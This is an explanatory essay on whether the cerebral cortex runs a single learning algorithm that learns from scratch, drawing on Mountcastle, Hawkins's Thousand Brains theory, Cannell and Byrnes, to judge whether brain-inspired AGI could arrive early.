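# Whether a simple cortical learning algorithm would let brain-inspired AI arrive early

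## What is the claim, and what must one know about the brain to follow it?

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and people need it to recognise faces, speak, plan and do most of what we call thinking. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers believe that the cortex starts with no useful knowledge and learns nearly everything during life, using roughly one algorithm throughout. If so, researchers might work out that algorithm and write it as software long before anyone could scan a human brain and simulate it cell by cell.

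Vernon Mountcastle, an American neuroscientist, proposed the idea of a single cortical algorithm in 1978, and Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who took up brain research, brought it to a wide readership. The version most relevant to AI forecasts comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) expects superintelligent AI built on the brain's methods "between 5 and 25 years from now", though he says it could be more or less. Many neuroscientists think that understanding the brain will take centuries, and Byrnes spends much of his argument trying to explain how both estimates could be right.

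### The parts of the brain

An adult human brain weighs about 1,400 grams on average (Pittella, 2024, *The uniqueness of the human brain*). Its signalling cells, neurons, send brief electrical pulses called spikes down long fibres. Where a fibre meets another neuron there is usually a synapse, a junction where the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses can grow stronger or weaker with experience, and on the conventional view, lasting changes in and around them store most of what a person learns.

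Most papers give the brain 86 billion neurons, and Pittella puts about 16 billion of them in the cortex. These figures are less certain than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a 2009 study of four men's brains, which supports only the statement that the average lies somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Estimates of synapses are even less certain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the average number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron and halves the result, since each synapse joins two cells, so any error in the neuron count also affects the synapse estimate. The argument about the cortex does not need exact totals, but the spread suggests how far neuroscience is from an inventory of the brain's parts.

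The cortex is a large sheet, only a few millimetres thick, that is folded to fit inside the skull. Most of it has six layers, though some regions have as few as three. The layers differ in their cells and connections; layer 4, for instance, is a main entry point for incoming signals. The six-layered part is called the neocortex, and from here on "cortex" will mean only that part.

Anatomists also divide the sheet into areas, such as the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. A widely used map by Glasser and colleagues, from 2016, has 180 areas in each hemisphere. They drew it from averaged brain scans of 210 healthy young adults and put a border wherever the cortex changed sharply in thickness, myelin content (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres), connections or function. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* reports that 97 of the 180 had not been described before.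 *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex* (Nieuwenhuys and Broere, 2023) notes that two other groups, working from different evidence, also arrived at about 180. So the cortex has distinct parts, and the dispute is over whether they work by different methods or apply one method to different inputs.

The thalamus, beneath the cortex near the centre of the brain, relays most sensory signals to the cortex and carries signals between cortical areas. Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, treats it largely as part of the cortex's algorithm. The striatum, also beneath the cortex, takes input from most of the cortex and helps select actions based on past reward. The cerebellum, at the back of the skull, is best known for fine-tuning movement. It contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, more than half the neurons in the brain, yet people can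 live independently and hold a job without a cerebellum.

The hypothalamus and the brainstem are small and evolutionarily old, and animals need them from birth. They handle hunger, body temperature, vomiting, goosebumps and many other fixed reactions. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the animal run. The hypothalamus and brainstem also send the rest of the brain signals about what counts as good or bad for the animal.

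Byrnes divides the human brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex and striatum, which Byrnes estimates fill about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum, which fills about 10%. "Cortex" here includes the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, and part of the amygdala. The steering subsystem fills the remaining volume, less than a tenth, and consists of the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other parts that Byrnes regards as mostly innate.

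### A learning algorithm and what it has learned

The argument depends on a distinction that is easiest to see in a machine, such as a program that uses an artificial neural network to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on. The programmer starts the weights at random values, so the network's answers are useless at first.

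Then training begins. The program feeds in a photograph of a dog, compares the network's answer with the correct label, and computes a number L, the loss, which is larger the worse the answer was. For each weight w it works out how L would change if w rose slightly, and then it shifts w a little in the direction that lowers L:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. It is a hyperparameter, meaning somebody chooses it beforehand and this rule never changes it. After many passes through a large collection of photographs, the network sorts new pictures well.

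The code for all this can fit in a few hundred lines, and a student can understand it in a term. The trained network is much harder to understand. It contains millions of weights that nobody wrote, and working out what a given one contributes is a research problem. But an engineer can build a second classifier without solving that problem, using only the short code and a supply of photographs.

In the analogy, the cortex's learning algorithm corresponds to the code, and an adult's knowledge of French, or of old schoolfriends' faces, to the weights. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares understanding the brain well enough to build a comparable AI to knowing how to train an image network, and understanding the brain in full to knowing how the trained network works. Neuroscientists who say that understanding the brain will take centuries may well mean understanding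 it in full.

A classifier also has an architecture, which is the programmer's choice of how many layers to use and what connects to what. Brains have one too, and genes set much of it. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte and has to describe the whole body, so Byrnes finds it hard to believe that it could specify the exact connections of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. For the cortex, the genome's size is likewise a good reason to think that genes don't specify an adult's knowledge synapse by synapse. It is a much weaker reason to think that the learning algorithm is simple, because a gigabyte of irregular, special-purpose instructions would still be extremely hard to decipher.

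### Two routes from brain to machine

Brain-inspired AI would use the brain's learning algorithm but not copy the rest of the brain. Byrnes's *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* defines it as copying or reinventing the brain's high-level data structures and algorithms, without low-level details such as spiking neurons. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The resulting system would have no person's memories. Like the untrained classifier, it would start without knowledge and need training.

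Whole brain emulation aims to copy one particular brain, including its memories. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of physical detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

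To emulate a brain, researchers first record as many of its neurons as they can while it is alive. After death they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, photograph the sections under an electron microscope and trace every neuron and synapse through the stack. They must then turn the resulting map, called a connectome, into a running model and give that model a real or virtual body that can sense and move.

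Emulation, at least in its purest form, requires implementation-level understanding of how each kind of cell and synapse behaves, regardless of what the whole is for, while brain-inspired AI requires algorithm-level understanding of the procedure the cells carry out together. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a cluster of thirty-odd neurons in the digestive system of crustaceans. Researchers have its connectome and have studied it for decades, but still cannot fully explain how it works. Its job is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in a single line of code. (Byrnes takes the history from a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, and admits to not having checked the references.) The example favours the argument, because a rhythm is easy to recognise from outside, and no one has an equally clear description of what a patch of cortex computes.

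### The argument in five premises

The case for an early arrival needs five things to be true.

1. The cortex runs roughly one algorithm. If each of the 180 areas works by a method of its own, then a full account of the visual cortex would reveal little about language or planning, and the research would have to start again many times over. The essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* includes a picture of how this could be so even though the areas look alike and adapt to unusual inputs. Patches of cortex might resemble stem cells, with a stock of prewritten responses from which the arriving signals select one.

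2. The cortex learns its content from scratch. Suppose instead that evolution has stocked it with knowledge, perhaps a rudimentary grammar or a notion of solid objects. A copy of the learning algorithm alone would then lack something that every baby has. Researchers would need to extract that inheritance from the brain as well, or make up for it with extra training.

3. The algorithm is simple enough for foreseeable research to find. This could be false even if the cortex is perfectly uniform and perfectly blank at the start, since one algorithm may still be one very hard algorithm. Byrnes doubts that it is. Human brains invented quantum mechanics, which is nothing like the problems our ancestors faced, and Byrnes thinks only a method resting on very general regularities ("patterns tend to recur", for example) could stretch that far. If the premise fails, brain-inspired AI remains possible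 and simply isn't early.

4. With modest additions, the algorithm is enough for a capable AI. A cortex on its own has no goals, so something must supply drives and rewards. The list in *Two subsystems* is short and tentative: curiosity, perhaps a pull towards human speech and activity, and some signals that help to set up the architecture. Byrnes would also include an equivalent of the striatum. The neuroscience researcher who wrote Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* has suggested since 2016 that evolution built many highly specific training signals, each suited to a different part of the cortex. If human-like competence depends on most of them, the algorithm's discoverers would own a powerful learner that fails to learn what matters.

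5. Finding and coding the algorithm takes less time than scanning and simulating a brain. If this is wrong, emulations come first, and they might then help to find the algorithm. Byrnes argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that work towards emulation would itself teach researchers enough to build brain-like AI before any emulation was ready. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees about the need for such understanding. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Hanson reasons that evolution designed brain cells to process signals, so engineers should be able to read and copy that processing cell by cell without knowing what it all adds up to. Hanson's stated deadline for understanding the cells, though, is "within a millennium at the most", which is hardly a rival forecast.

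The five claims are not independent. If they were, and each were 80% likely, all five would be true only about a third of the time. If a single algorithm ends up handling both vision and speech, learning is the obvious explanation for the difference, so evidence for uniformity is also evidence for learning from scratch. Both claims make it more plausible that the algorithm is within reach, because they leave less innate machinery to decipher.

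Byrnes is confident that the cortex is more or less uniform, but thinks the forecast would hold even if it were not. Byrnes argues that any algorithm that learns from scratch has to exploit broad regularities, so each one should be fairly simple even if the cortex uses several. Researchers could copy the differences between cortical areas from the neuroscience literature instead of reinventing them. Some of those differences may not matter, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

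The forecast doesn't require every part of the cortex to run the same learning algorithm, but the number of distinct algorithms does have to be small. Half a dozen would only slow things down. If 50,000 parts of the cortex ran 50,000 wildly different algorithms, the forecast would fail however simple each one was, even though Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch would still apply. Byrnes raises this possibility but does not believe it.

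## What did Mountcastle and Hawkins propose about the cortex?

In 1957 Mountcastle, who worked at Johns Hopkins University, reported that neurons stacked one above another in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch respond to the same patch of skin. Neurons a little to one side respond to a neighbouring patch. He called such a stack a column. Over the next two decades physiologists found columns in other areas too, and Mountcastle came to suspect that the whole cortex was one small circuit copied many times.

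He made the case in an essay in Edelman and Mountcastle's *The Mindful Brain* (1978). Areas of cortex that handle sound, touch and muscle control have the same layers, much the same types of cell and similar wiring between the cells. Circuits that look alike probably process signals alike. If so, an area is visual or motor because of where its inputs come from and where its outputs go. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* reproduces the passage where he writes that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex".

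Mountcastle did not mean that any part of an adult's cortex could stand in for any other. The psychologist Karl Lashley had argued something like that from experiments on brain-damaged rats, and Mountcastle wrote that his own idea was unrelated. *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes Hawkins's account, in which Mountcastle accepted that genes determine which areas connect to each other and attributed the small visible differences between areas to those connections.

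Mountcastle's essay did not specify an algorithm. He wrote only that the "processing function" of the cortex's modules was similar everywhere; "algorithm" is Hawkins's word, as The Information Philosopher points out. Similar processing also does not imply that the cortex learns from scratch. Mountcastle did say that working out the local circuit in one area would reveal something about the whole cortex.

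### Prediction and stored sequences

Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, tried to fulfill that promise. In 1980 he had written to Gordon Moore of Intel asking to start a brain research group there. In his popular book *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, he called Mountcastle's essay "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience" and proposed an algorithm to go with it.

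Hawkins starts from prediction. Someone who picks up a familiar cup notices a new chip in the rim at once, so the brain must have expected the rim to feel a certain way, even though the person was not aware of expecting anything. Hawkins argued that to predict like this, the cortex has to store sequences of patterns, retrieve a stored sequence from a fragment that resembles it, and keep its memories in a form that survives changes of detail. Remembering a tune involves all three. A few notes bring back the whole song, each note brings the next to mind, and the song is still recognizable in a different key.

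The theoretical neuroscientist Peter Dayan shared many of Hawkins's hunches, but his review of the book, *Palmistry* (2004), was somewhat exasperated. He judged this kind of recall to be a weaker version of methods his field already had, in which a network learns the statistical structure of its inputs without a teacher and uses it to infer what is missing. He also objected that a system that tries to predict everything will waste capacity on things like the texture of a carpet, which is full of structure, almost none of it useful. Something has to mark what matters, and most neuroscientists look for that signal below the cortex, in regions the book ignores. Dayan also warned that sequence models could not handle long-distance dependencies in language, such as agreement between a subject and a faraway verb, but language models trained to predict text have since learned to do so.

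Hawkins moved towards Dayan's field over the next few years. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits*, George and Hawkins (2009) described Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a hierarchy of identical units. Each unit detects patterns that occur together and stores Markov chains, models in which the current pattern sets the odds of the next one. The units exchange probabilities using a standard method for combining evidence across a network. George and Hawkins derived a circuit of neurons from two constraints, these calculations and the anatomy of the cortex, and applied it to an illusion in which people see an edge that is not in the picture.

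### Adding movement

The theory still lacked an account of movement. Sensory input changes mostly because the body moves. The eyes jump about three times a second, and fingers slide over whatever they hold. To predict what a fingertip will feel next, the brain needs to represent where the finger will be on the object. The finger's position relative to the body is not enough, because the object may be anywhere.

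Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017), in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World*, therefore proposed that every column receives both a sensed feature and a signal for that feature's location on the object. The location is given in a reference frame, a coordinate system fixed to the object, so a cup's handle keeps the same coordinates when someone turns the cup. A column's model of a cup is then a list of features at locations, rather like a computer-aided design file.

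In the simulations, a column's input layer contains 150 to 250 thin vertical groups of 16 cells, and all the cells in a group respond to the same feature. The location signal cannot make a cell fire, but it can prime one to fire slightly before the other 15 and silence them. That cell's activity then represents the feature at that location. A second layer collects these signals as the sensor moves, while its own pattern of activity, which represents the object, stays the same.

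Learning is local, unlike in the photograph classifier, where a central procedure computes a loss and sends a correction to each weight. When a cell fires, its synapses that were active just before grow more permanent and its inactive ones grow less so. A synapse counts as connected once its permanence passes a threshold. With these rules, a small single-column network learned to recognise hundreds of objects, each with tens of features. This is reasonable evidence that the mechanism can work, but not that the cortex uses it.

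In 2017 it was unclear where the location signal came from. Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, proposed an answer based on grid cells, neurons best known from the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced points as an animal walks about, and together they keep track of where it is. In a simple one-dimensional example, three rings have 7, 8 and 9 cells, with one cell active in each, and every step to the right moves the activity one place round each ring. The combination repeats only after 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 steps, so 24 cells are enough to represent 504 positions. Hawkins proposes that every column has cells of this kind and uses them to track where on a cup a finger is touching or the eye is looking, instead of where an animal is in a room.

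### One finger, then three

Hawkins and colleagues ask the reader to imagine reaching into a black box that holds a coffee cup. To keep the steps simple, suppose the person knows only three objects, and that these are what a finger would meet at three places on each:

| Place on the object | Cup | Tumbler | Jug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway up one side | smooth wall | smooth wall | smooth wall |
| Three centimetres higher | rim | rim | smooth wall |
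| Halfway up, a quarter-turn round | handle | smooth wall | handle |

One finger first touches a smooth wall, which all three objects have at that location, so the column activates its representations of all three. The finger moves up three centimetres, the movement signal updates the location, and the finger touches a rim, which rules out the jug. It then moves down and a quarter-turn round and touches a handle, which rules out the tumbler. No single touch was enough to identify the object, because the jug has a handle in the same place.

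If three fingers touch all three places at once, the first column is left with the cup, tumbler and jug, the second with the cup and tumbler, and the third with the cup and jug. Long-range connections join the object layers of the three columns, and through earlier learning the cells for "cup" in one column excite the cells for "cup" in the others. The cup has support from all three columns, while the tumbler and the jug each have support from only two, so the cup's cells become the most active and suppress the rest. Hawkins calls this voting. Like moving one finger, voting finds the one object consistent with every observation, but it needs only a single grasp.

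The example and the 2017 simulations both simplify the problem by supplying each column with its location. Someone who touches an object in the dark can't tell where on a cup their finger has landed until they have reason to think it is a cup. A working system has to identify the object and the location together, which is considerably harder.

Vision researchers used to tell Hawkins that vision cannot depend on movement, because people can recognise a picture flashed too briefly for their eyes to move. In a 2025 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he answered that people need movement to learn an object, but that afterwards many columns can each take a small piece of the picture and reach agreement by voting, without movement.

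The theory gets its name from the idea that thousands of columns, for sight as well as touch, each have their own model of an object such as a cup. Hawkins estimates that humans have about 150,000 columns, each covering roughly a square millimetre and containing 50,000 to 100,000 neurons. His more recent work gives a diameter of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres, which would mean at least three times as many columns. Some neuroscientists doubt that columns are real units.

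### Connections between areas

Voting accounts for only some of the cortex's long-range wiring. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) try to explain the rest, starting with the thalamus. If a reader tilts their head by 20 degrees, the letters reach the eye at an unfamiliar angle, yet reading is no harder. The brain must rotate the sensory signal back before comparing it with stored models. It must also rotate the movement signals, or the column's estimate of location will drift off the line of text.

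Hawkins and colleagues propose that the thalamus does this job. They suggest that a relay cell in the thalamus can receive signals from several cells in the eye and pass on one at a time, whereas on the textbook view it passes on the signal of just one cell. Feedback from the deepest layer of the cortex would select which signal to pass on, and switching the selection across a small patch of relay cells would in effect rotate the image. They cite a 1999 experiment on monkeys in tilting chairs, in which some neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to an edge in the same way however the animal was tilted.

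The second part of the extension concerns hierarchy. Hawkins and colleagues think that columns at every level model whole objects, whereas on the usual account the first visual area detects edges, later ones detect shapes, and whole objects appear only near the top. They think the hierarchy records which objects are parts of others. In their example of a cup with a logo, a column in a lower area represents the logo while a column in a higher area, with its input centred on the same spot, represents the cup. The upward connection carries the logo's identity to the higher column, which treats it as a feature at the current location on the cup. The downward connection carries a prediction of which object the lower column should be sensing and which point on it. The columns learn this link one location at a time, so they can also represent a logo that bends halfway along. Two levels can represent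 any depth of nesting by shifting attention, for example from a dog and its head to the head and its eye.

It is hard to judge how much of this to believe. Hawkins and colleagues say they worked out that relay cells must receive input from several cells in the eye, then searched the literature and found that others had recently reported this. But the neuroscience literature is so large that finding a wanted connection somewhere in it is weak evidence. Tests of their new predictions would be better evidence. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge only when it bounds an object on a particular side, and the theory predicts that such a neuron will keep responding to its place on a familiar object after the object turns. A 2021 study gave partial support, but it used squares, which look the same after a quarter-turn. Hawkins and colleagues have no detailed account of how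 the thalamus would calculate the angle between logo and cup, and offer only a "best guess" about relative size. When they revised the paper in August 2026, they had not tested the learning of composite objects in a computer model.

The extension also makes the algorithm longer, because evolution would have had to build coordinate systems, rotation, scaling, voting and part-whole links into every column. A newborn's columns could have all of these and still hold no knowledge of cups, so the cortex could still learn from scratch. But a short algorithm looks less likely than it did in 2004.

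### Local variations

The cortex visibly varies between areas, and the usual counterexample to uniformity is the primary visual cortex of monkeys and humans, which has extra layers. Hawkins said on The Jim Rutt Show that such differences are tweaks to a common algorithm. Dogs, cats and rats lack those layers and can still see, so the layers may improve primate vision but aren't necessary for vision. A contributor to *How homogeneous is the neocortex?*, a thread on the forum of Hawkins's company Numenta, adds that Mountcastle knew about such variations. Hawkins advises finding what the areas have in common first and returning to the differences later.

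This is a sensible way to do research, and a good answer about vision. It gives less support to a forecast about human-level AI, which depends on abilities that dogs and rats don't have. If some of those abilities rest on tweaks, researchers would have to find the tweaks too.

Hawkins relies on the cortex's uniformity most when he explains abstract thought. He holds that people also store their knowledge of mathematics or democracy in reference frames, and move through it much as a finger moves over a cup. A historian might arrange events by place or by date, and a mathematician who transforms an equation might be making a kind of movement. Hawkins admitted in the same interview that he has only parts of an answer here. He is confident because the cortical areas involved look almost the same as those for sight and touch, which is the same inference Mountcastle made. The cup example therefore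 cannot serve as independent evidence that one algorithm handles everything.

### The forecast

In 2019, on Lex Fridman's podcast about AI, Hawkins forecast that machines with human-like intelligence could arrive in less than 20 years, so before 2039, which falls inside Byrnes's range. He believed that he had the right framework and only details remained. His forecast depended on AI researchers taking up his ideas.

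There is some reason to discount this. The location signal, which the theory now depends on, was published 13 years after *On Intelligence*, and the roles for the thalamus and the hierarchy came six years after the forecast. Hawkins has thought more than once that he had found the framework, and he may have to revise it again. AI researchers have mostly stayed with deep learning.

Hawkins doesn't think his machines need much else from the brain. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that fear, hunger and the urge to reproduce come from the older parts, and that an intelligent machine can do without them. Its designers would add some basic movements and choose its goals. He also doesn't think the machines need to copy the cortex cell by cell. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes software made of "learning modules" modelled on columns. The software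 doesn't simulate spikes, and the team is willing to depart from biology wherever an engineering solution works better. Early tests covered object recognition, which is far short of general intelligence. If Hawkins is right about the older parts, there are few things to reverse-engineer, and early arrival is more plausible. But Dayan's complaint about missing value signals applies here too, and Byrnes thinks Hawkins badly underrates the problem of motivation.

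### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell reached a similar view through machine learning. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) contrasts this view with that of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that evolution has given the mind specialised programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. Cannell argues that people learn nearly all such programs, and are born with a rough architecture, a small library of simple circuits, and the machinery for learning and reward, which he concedes is "somewhat complicated".

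Unlike Hawkins, Cannell proposes that the cortex has a controller. Tasks such as reading or counting the objects in a scene require results from one area of the cortex to reach another at the right moment. Cannell thinks the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that include the striatum, do this routing. He compares them to a computer's central processor, which directs the areas of the cortex as general-purpose units. In his account, the basal ganglia learn their job too. Like Byrnes, Cannell includes part of the older brain that Hawkins leaves aside.

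Unlike Hawkins, who wants to replace deep learning, Cannell took its successes as evidence that a simple architecture with a general learning method is enough. He notes that many different learning algorithms, trained on natural sensory data, develop features like those of the cortex, and he calls this a computational proof that one algorithm could account for the whole cortex. The evidence is weaker than a proof, because if many algorithms produce the same features, finding those features in two areas of the cortex does not show that both areas run the same algorithm. It is still encouraging for anyone hoping to build such a machine soon, because an algorithm that only resembles the brain's might be enough.

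## What does it mean for the cortex to learn from scratch?

Hawkins and Cannell both hold that people acquire nearly all of the cortex's knowledge during life. Byrnes defines this idea precisely enough for evidence to contradict it. In the January 2026 revision of *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a part of the brain learns from scratch if it starts out useless to the animal, "outputting fitness-improving signals no more often than chance", and becomes useful only by learning within the animal's lifetime. An untrained photograph classifier fits this definition. So does a blank flash drive, which holds nothing useful until someone saves data to it. Byrnes suggests that neuroscientists compare this to the hippocampus, because the ability to recall memories helps an adult animal a great deal but is useless to an animal that has no memories yet. He thinks the whole cortex is a very elaborate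 memory system of this kind.

The lifetime in the definition begins before birth. Byrnes often writes "at birth" as shorthand, but he concedes in a footnote that a fetus already has sounds, signals from its own organs and the results of its own movements to learn from. It may also have retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eye can see. So a newborn whose cortex did something useful would not refute the hypothesis. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test.

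Byrnes applies the definition to the whole learning subsystem, more than 90% of the human brain by volume. In July 2024 he lowered that figure from 96% by taking out the thalamus, which does other things besides helping to run the cortex's algorithm, and the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum. He now regards parts of the pallidum as an extension of the brainstem. He also expects minor exceptions, perhaps including the olfactory bulb, which handles smell. The forecast could still hold with many small exceptions, but a large one in the areas that handle language or planning would weaken it.

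### Blank slates, nurture and plasticity

A cortex that learns from scratch is not a blank slate, because genes would still supply the rules for changing connections, the rules for turning stored information into output, the large-scale wiring, and hyperparameters such as learning rates, which may change with age. These can make some patterns far easier to learn than others. Convolutional networks, a common kind of image classifier, check for the same small patterns at every position in a picture. They start with random weights and are useless until trained, but they learn to recognize images much faster than networks without this arrangement. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that engineers invented them for that reason. If the cortex has similar built-in assumptions, researchers will have to find those too.

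The hypothesis does not favour nurture over nature either. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can rate how good a song sounds but contains no instructions for singing one. A learning algorithm elsewhere in the bird's brain could arrive at the species' typical song by trying out sounds and keeping the ones that score well. The bird would have learned its song, but most people would still rightly call it innate. Real songbirds are more complicated. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, describes how young birds memorise an older bird's song and then practise thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to it. In that case the urge to copy is innate, but the bird learns from a tutor which song to aim for.

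Plasticity is a much broader notion than learning from scratch, since it covers any durable change in the brain under certain conditions. In mice, a connection in the hypothalamus strengthens when the animal wins fights, and a mouse that has won many becomes more aggressive. Byrnes compares the connection to a counter in a program, because it has a single adjustable quantity whose meaning evolution fixed in advance. The superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that turns the eyes towards sights and sounds, can realign its maps when an animal wears prism glasses, and Byrnes guesses that this might take only eight adjustable numbers. A system that learns from scratch may have millions and would probably work better if it were bigger, whereas it is hard to say what a bigger fight counter would be. Byrnes admits that there could be cases in between, though every example he has looked at fell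 clearly on one side.

### Does uniformity imply learning from scratch?

The definition doesn't require a single algorithm, so Byrnes's extreme case of 50,000 would still qualify. Conversely, a cortex could run one algorithm throughout and still start with knowledge, just as an engineer can copy a trained network and keep training it with the same code.

Byrnes nevertheless argues that anyone who accepts uniformity should also accept learning from scratch, since learning is the obvious way for one algorithm to do very different jobs. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can for example produce text, images, music or robot movements depending on their training. If the differences between areas were not learned, Byrnes writes, "I can't see any way to make sense of how that would work."

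The copied network suggests that evolution could have set different starting strengths for the synapses in different areas, so that the visual cortex began with rough edge detectors and the auditory cortex with something suited to speech, while the rule for changing the synapses stayed the same everywhere. Genes could do this by adjusting large groups of synapses at once instead of setting each one. Uniformity is therefore good evidence that learning accounts for most of the difference between an adult's visual and language areas, but much weaker evidence that the areas start out no better than chance, which the definition requires. The forecast needs only the first claim, because AI developers could probably replace a small head start with extra training.

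The same commenter asked why the cortex wouldn't have evolved to have a head start. Animals have seen edges for as long as they have had eyes, so an animal born with a cortex tuned to edges should have an advantage. Byrnes answered that a head start is impossible where the brain mixes its inputs at random.

### Random mixing

This argument concerns granule cells, which are found in the cerebellum, the hippocampus and layer 4 of many cortical areas. Fruit flies have similar cells in the mushroom body, a centre for learning. Each cell combines a few incoming signals. Neuroscientists think many of these cells perform pattern separation, in which inputs that overlap a good deal activate quite different sets of cells.

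An invented example shows the benefit. Four nerve fibres signal that a fruit is red, green, round or long. Red round fruit and green long fruit are good to eat, while red long fruit and green round fruit are poisonous. A neuron that simply adds up weighted signals from the four fibres can never learn to tell the good fruits from the poisonous ones. The two good fruits together use each of the four weights once, and so do the two poisonous ones, so both pairs have the same total. The neuron therefore cannot be above its threshold for both good fruits and below it for both poisonous ones.

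Now put a layer of granule cells in between. Holtrup, Khajeh and Lee (2026), in *Random innervation of cerebellar Purkinje cells*, write the output of such a layer as

ψ(x) = [Jx − θ]₊

where x lists the activity of the input fibres, J holds the fixed random connections, θ is a threshold, and the plus sign means that negative results become zero. Suppose there are six granule cells, each connected at random to two fibres with strength 1, and θ is 1. A granule cell then fires only when both of its fibres are active. A downstream neuron reads the six cells through adjustable weights, and only those weights change with learning. Two animals with identical genes might end up with this wiring:

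| Granule cell | Inputs in animal A | Inputs in animal B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, long | red, round |
| 2 | green, round | round, long |
| 3 | red, round | green, long |
| 4 | red, green | red, long |
| 5 | green, long | green, round |
| 6 | red, round | green, long |

In animal A, the good fruits activate cells 3, 5 and 6, and the poisonous ones activate cells 1 and 2. The downstream neuron only has to strengthen its connections from 3, 5 and 6, which is easy to learn. But if genes built that solution into animal B, it would reject red round fruit, which is good, and eat green round fruit, which is poisonous. It would judge the other two fruits correctly, so it would do no better than chance. Averaged over all possible random wirings, any weights that evolution could fix in advance would also do no better than chance.

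Byrnes concludes that nothing downstream of such a layer can be useful until it has learned, even if the animal would benefit from a head start. He suggests this could have evolved anyway because a wide random layer in front of one adjustable layer gives some of the benefit of a second adjustable layer without the difficulty of training two. Artificial networks pass corrections back through several layers of adjustable connections, which is probably hard for real neurons, whereas adjusting one layer is easy.

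The conclusion is a little too strong even if the mixing is perfectly random. Random wiring hides which inputs were active, but the layer's total activity still reflects how many were. A downstream neuron that responded to that total could, for instance, make an animal flinch at a sudden barrage of signals without any learning.

It is unclear whether the mixing is random. Byrnes points out that genetically identical flies have differently wired mushroom bodies. The evidence from the mouse cerebellum is mixed. *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells* (Han, Meral and Lichtman, 2026) reconstructed 53 granule cells and the 166 input terminals that feed them, then compared them with simulations in which each cell connects at random to terminals within reach. Pairs of real cells shared fewer terminals than in the simulations. Some granule cells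 also received an unusually large share of their input from terminals carrying a particular protein, and others from terminals without it. If granule cells differ chemically according to the inputs they receive, genes could in principle specify which of them downstream neurons respond to. But this was a small sample from one animal, and an earlier study cited in the paper found that cells shared more inputs than expected by chance, not fewer.

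At the next step, the wiring looks much more random. The fibres of the granule cells run past Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellum's outer layer. Holtrup and colleagues traced 4,485 of these fibres and found that each Purkinje cell connects to about half of those within reach, in a pattern that closely matches independent coin flips. When a fibre passed the same Purkinje cell twice, connecting the first time did not make it more likely to connect the second time. This supports Byrnes because it suggests that genes do not determine which fibre connects to which cell.

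Both of these mouse studies concern the cerebellum, but the forecast depends on the cortex. Some areas of the cortex have few or no granule cells. The commenter on Byrnes's post added that neighbouring cells in layer 4 tend to respond to similar things, and that their connections to the layers above target specific parts of the receiving neurons. Random mixing among neighbours does little harm if they carry much the same signal, so evolution could still have given the layers above a useful starting point based on position. Pattern separation therefore supports learning from scratch most strongly in the cerebellum, which Byrnes himself thinks an AI could do without.

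### The steering subsystem

If the cortex starts out useless, another part of the brain has to keep a young animal alive and direct its learning. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares this part to business logic, the code that handles arbitrary real-world requirements, such as which forms a company must attach to a California tax return. The genome needs plenty of business logic. An underfed animal should feel hungry, find food more rewarding, feel less pain and become less fertile, and no general learning principle would produce that list. On this account, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status largely because their brainstems reward different things, even though their cortices run similar algorithms.

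This division would explain why mammals process vision in both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus. The neuroscientist David Linden cites the duplication as an example of clumsy design, but Byrnes disagrees. A mouse runs from an approaching bird when it sees a dark shape expanding overhead. Genes cannot connect the running circuit to the right neurons in the visual cortex, because which neurons come to represent such a shape, if any do, depends on what that mouse has learned. The brainstem therefore needs its own crude detector.

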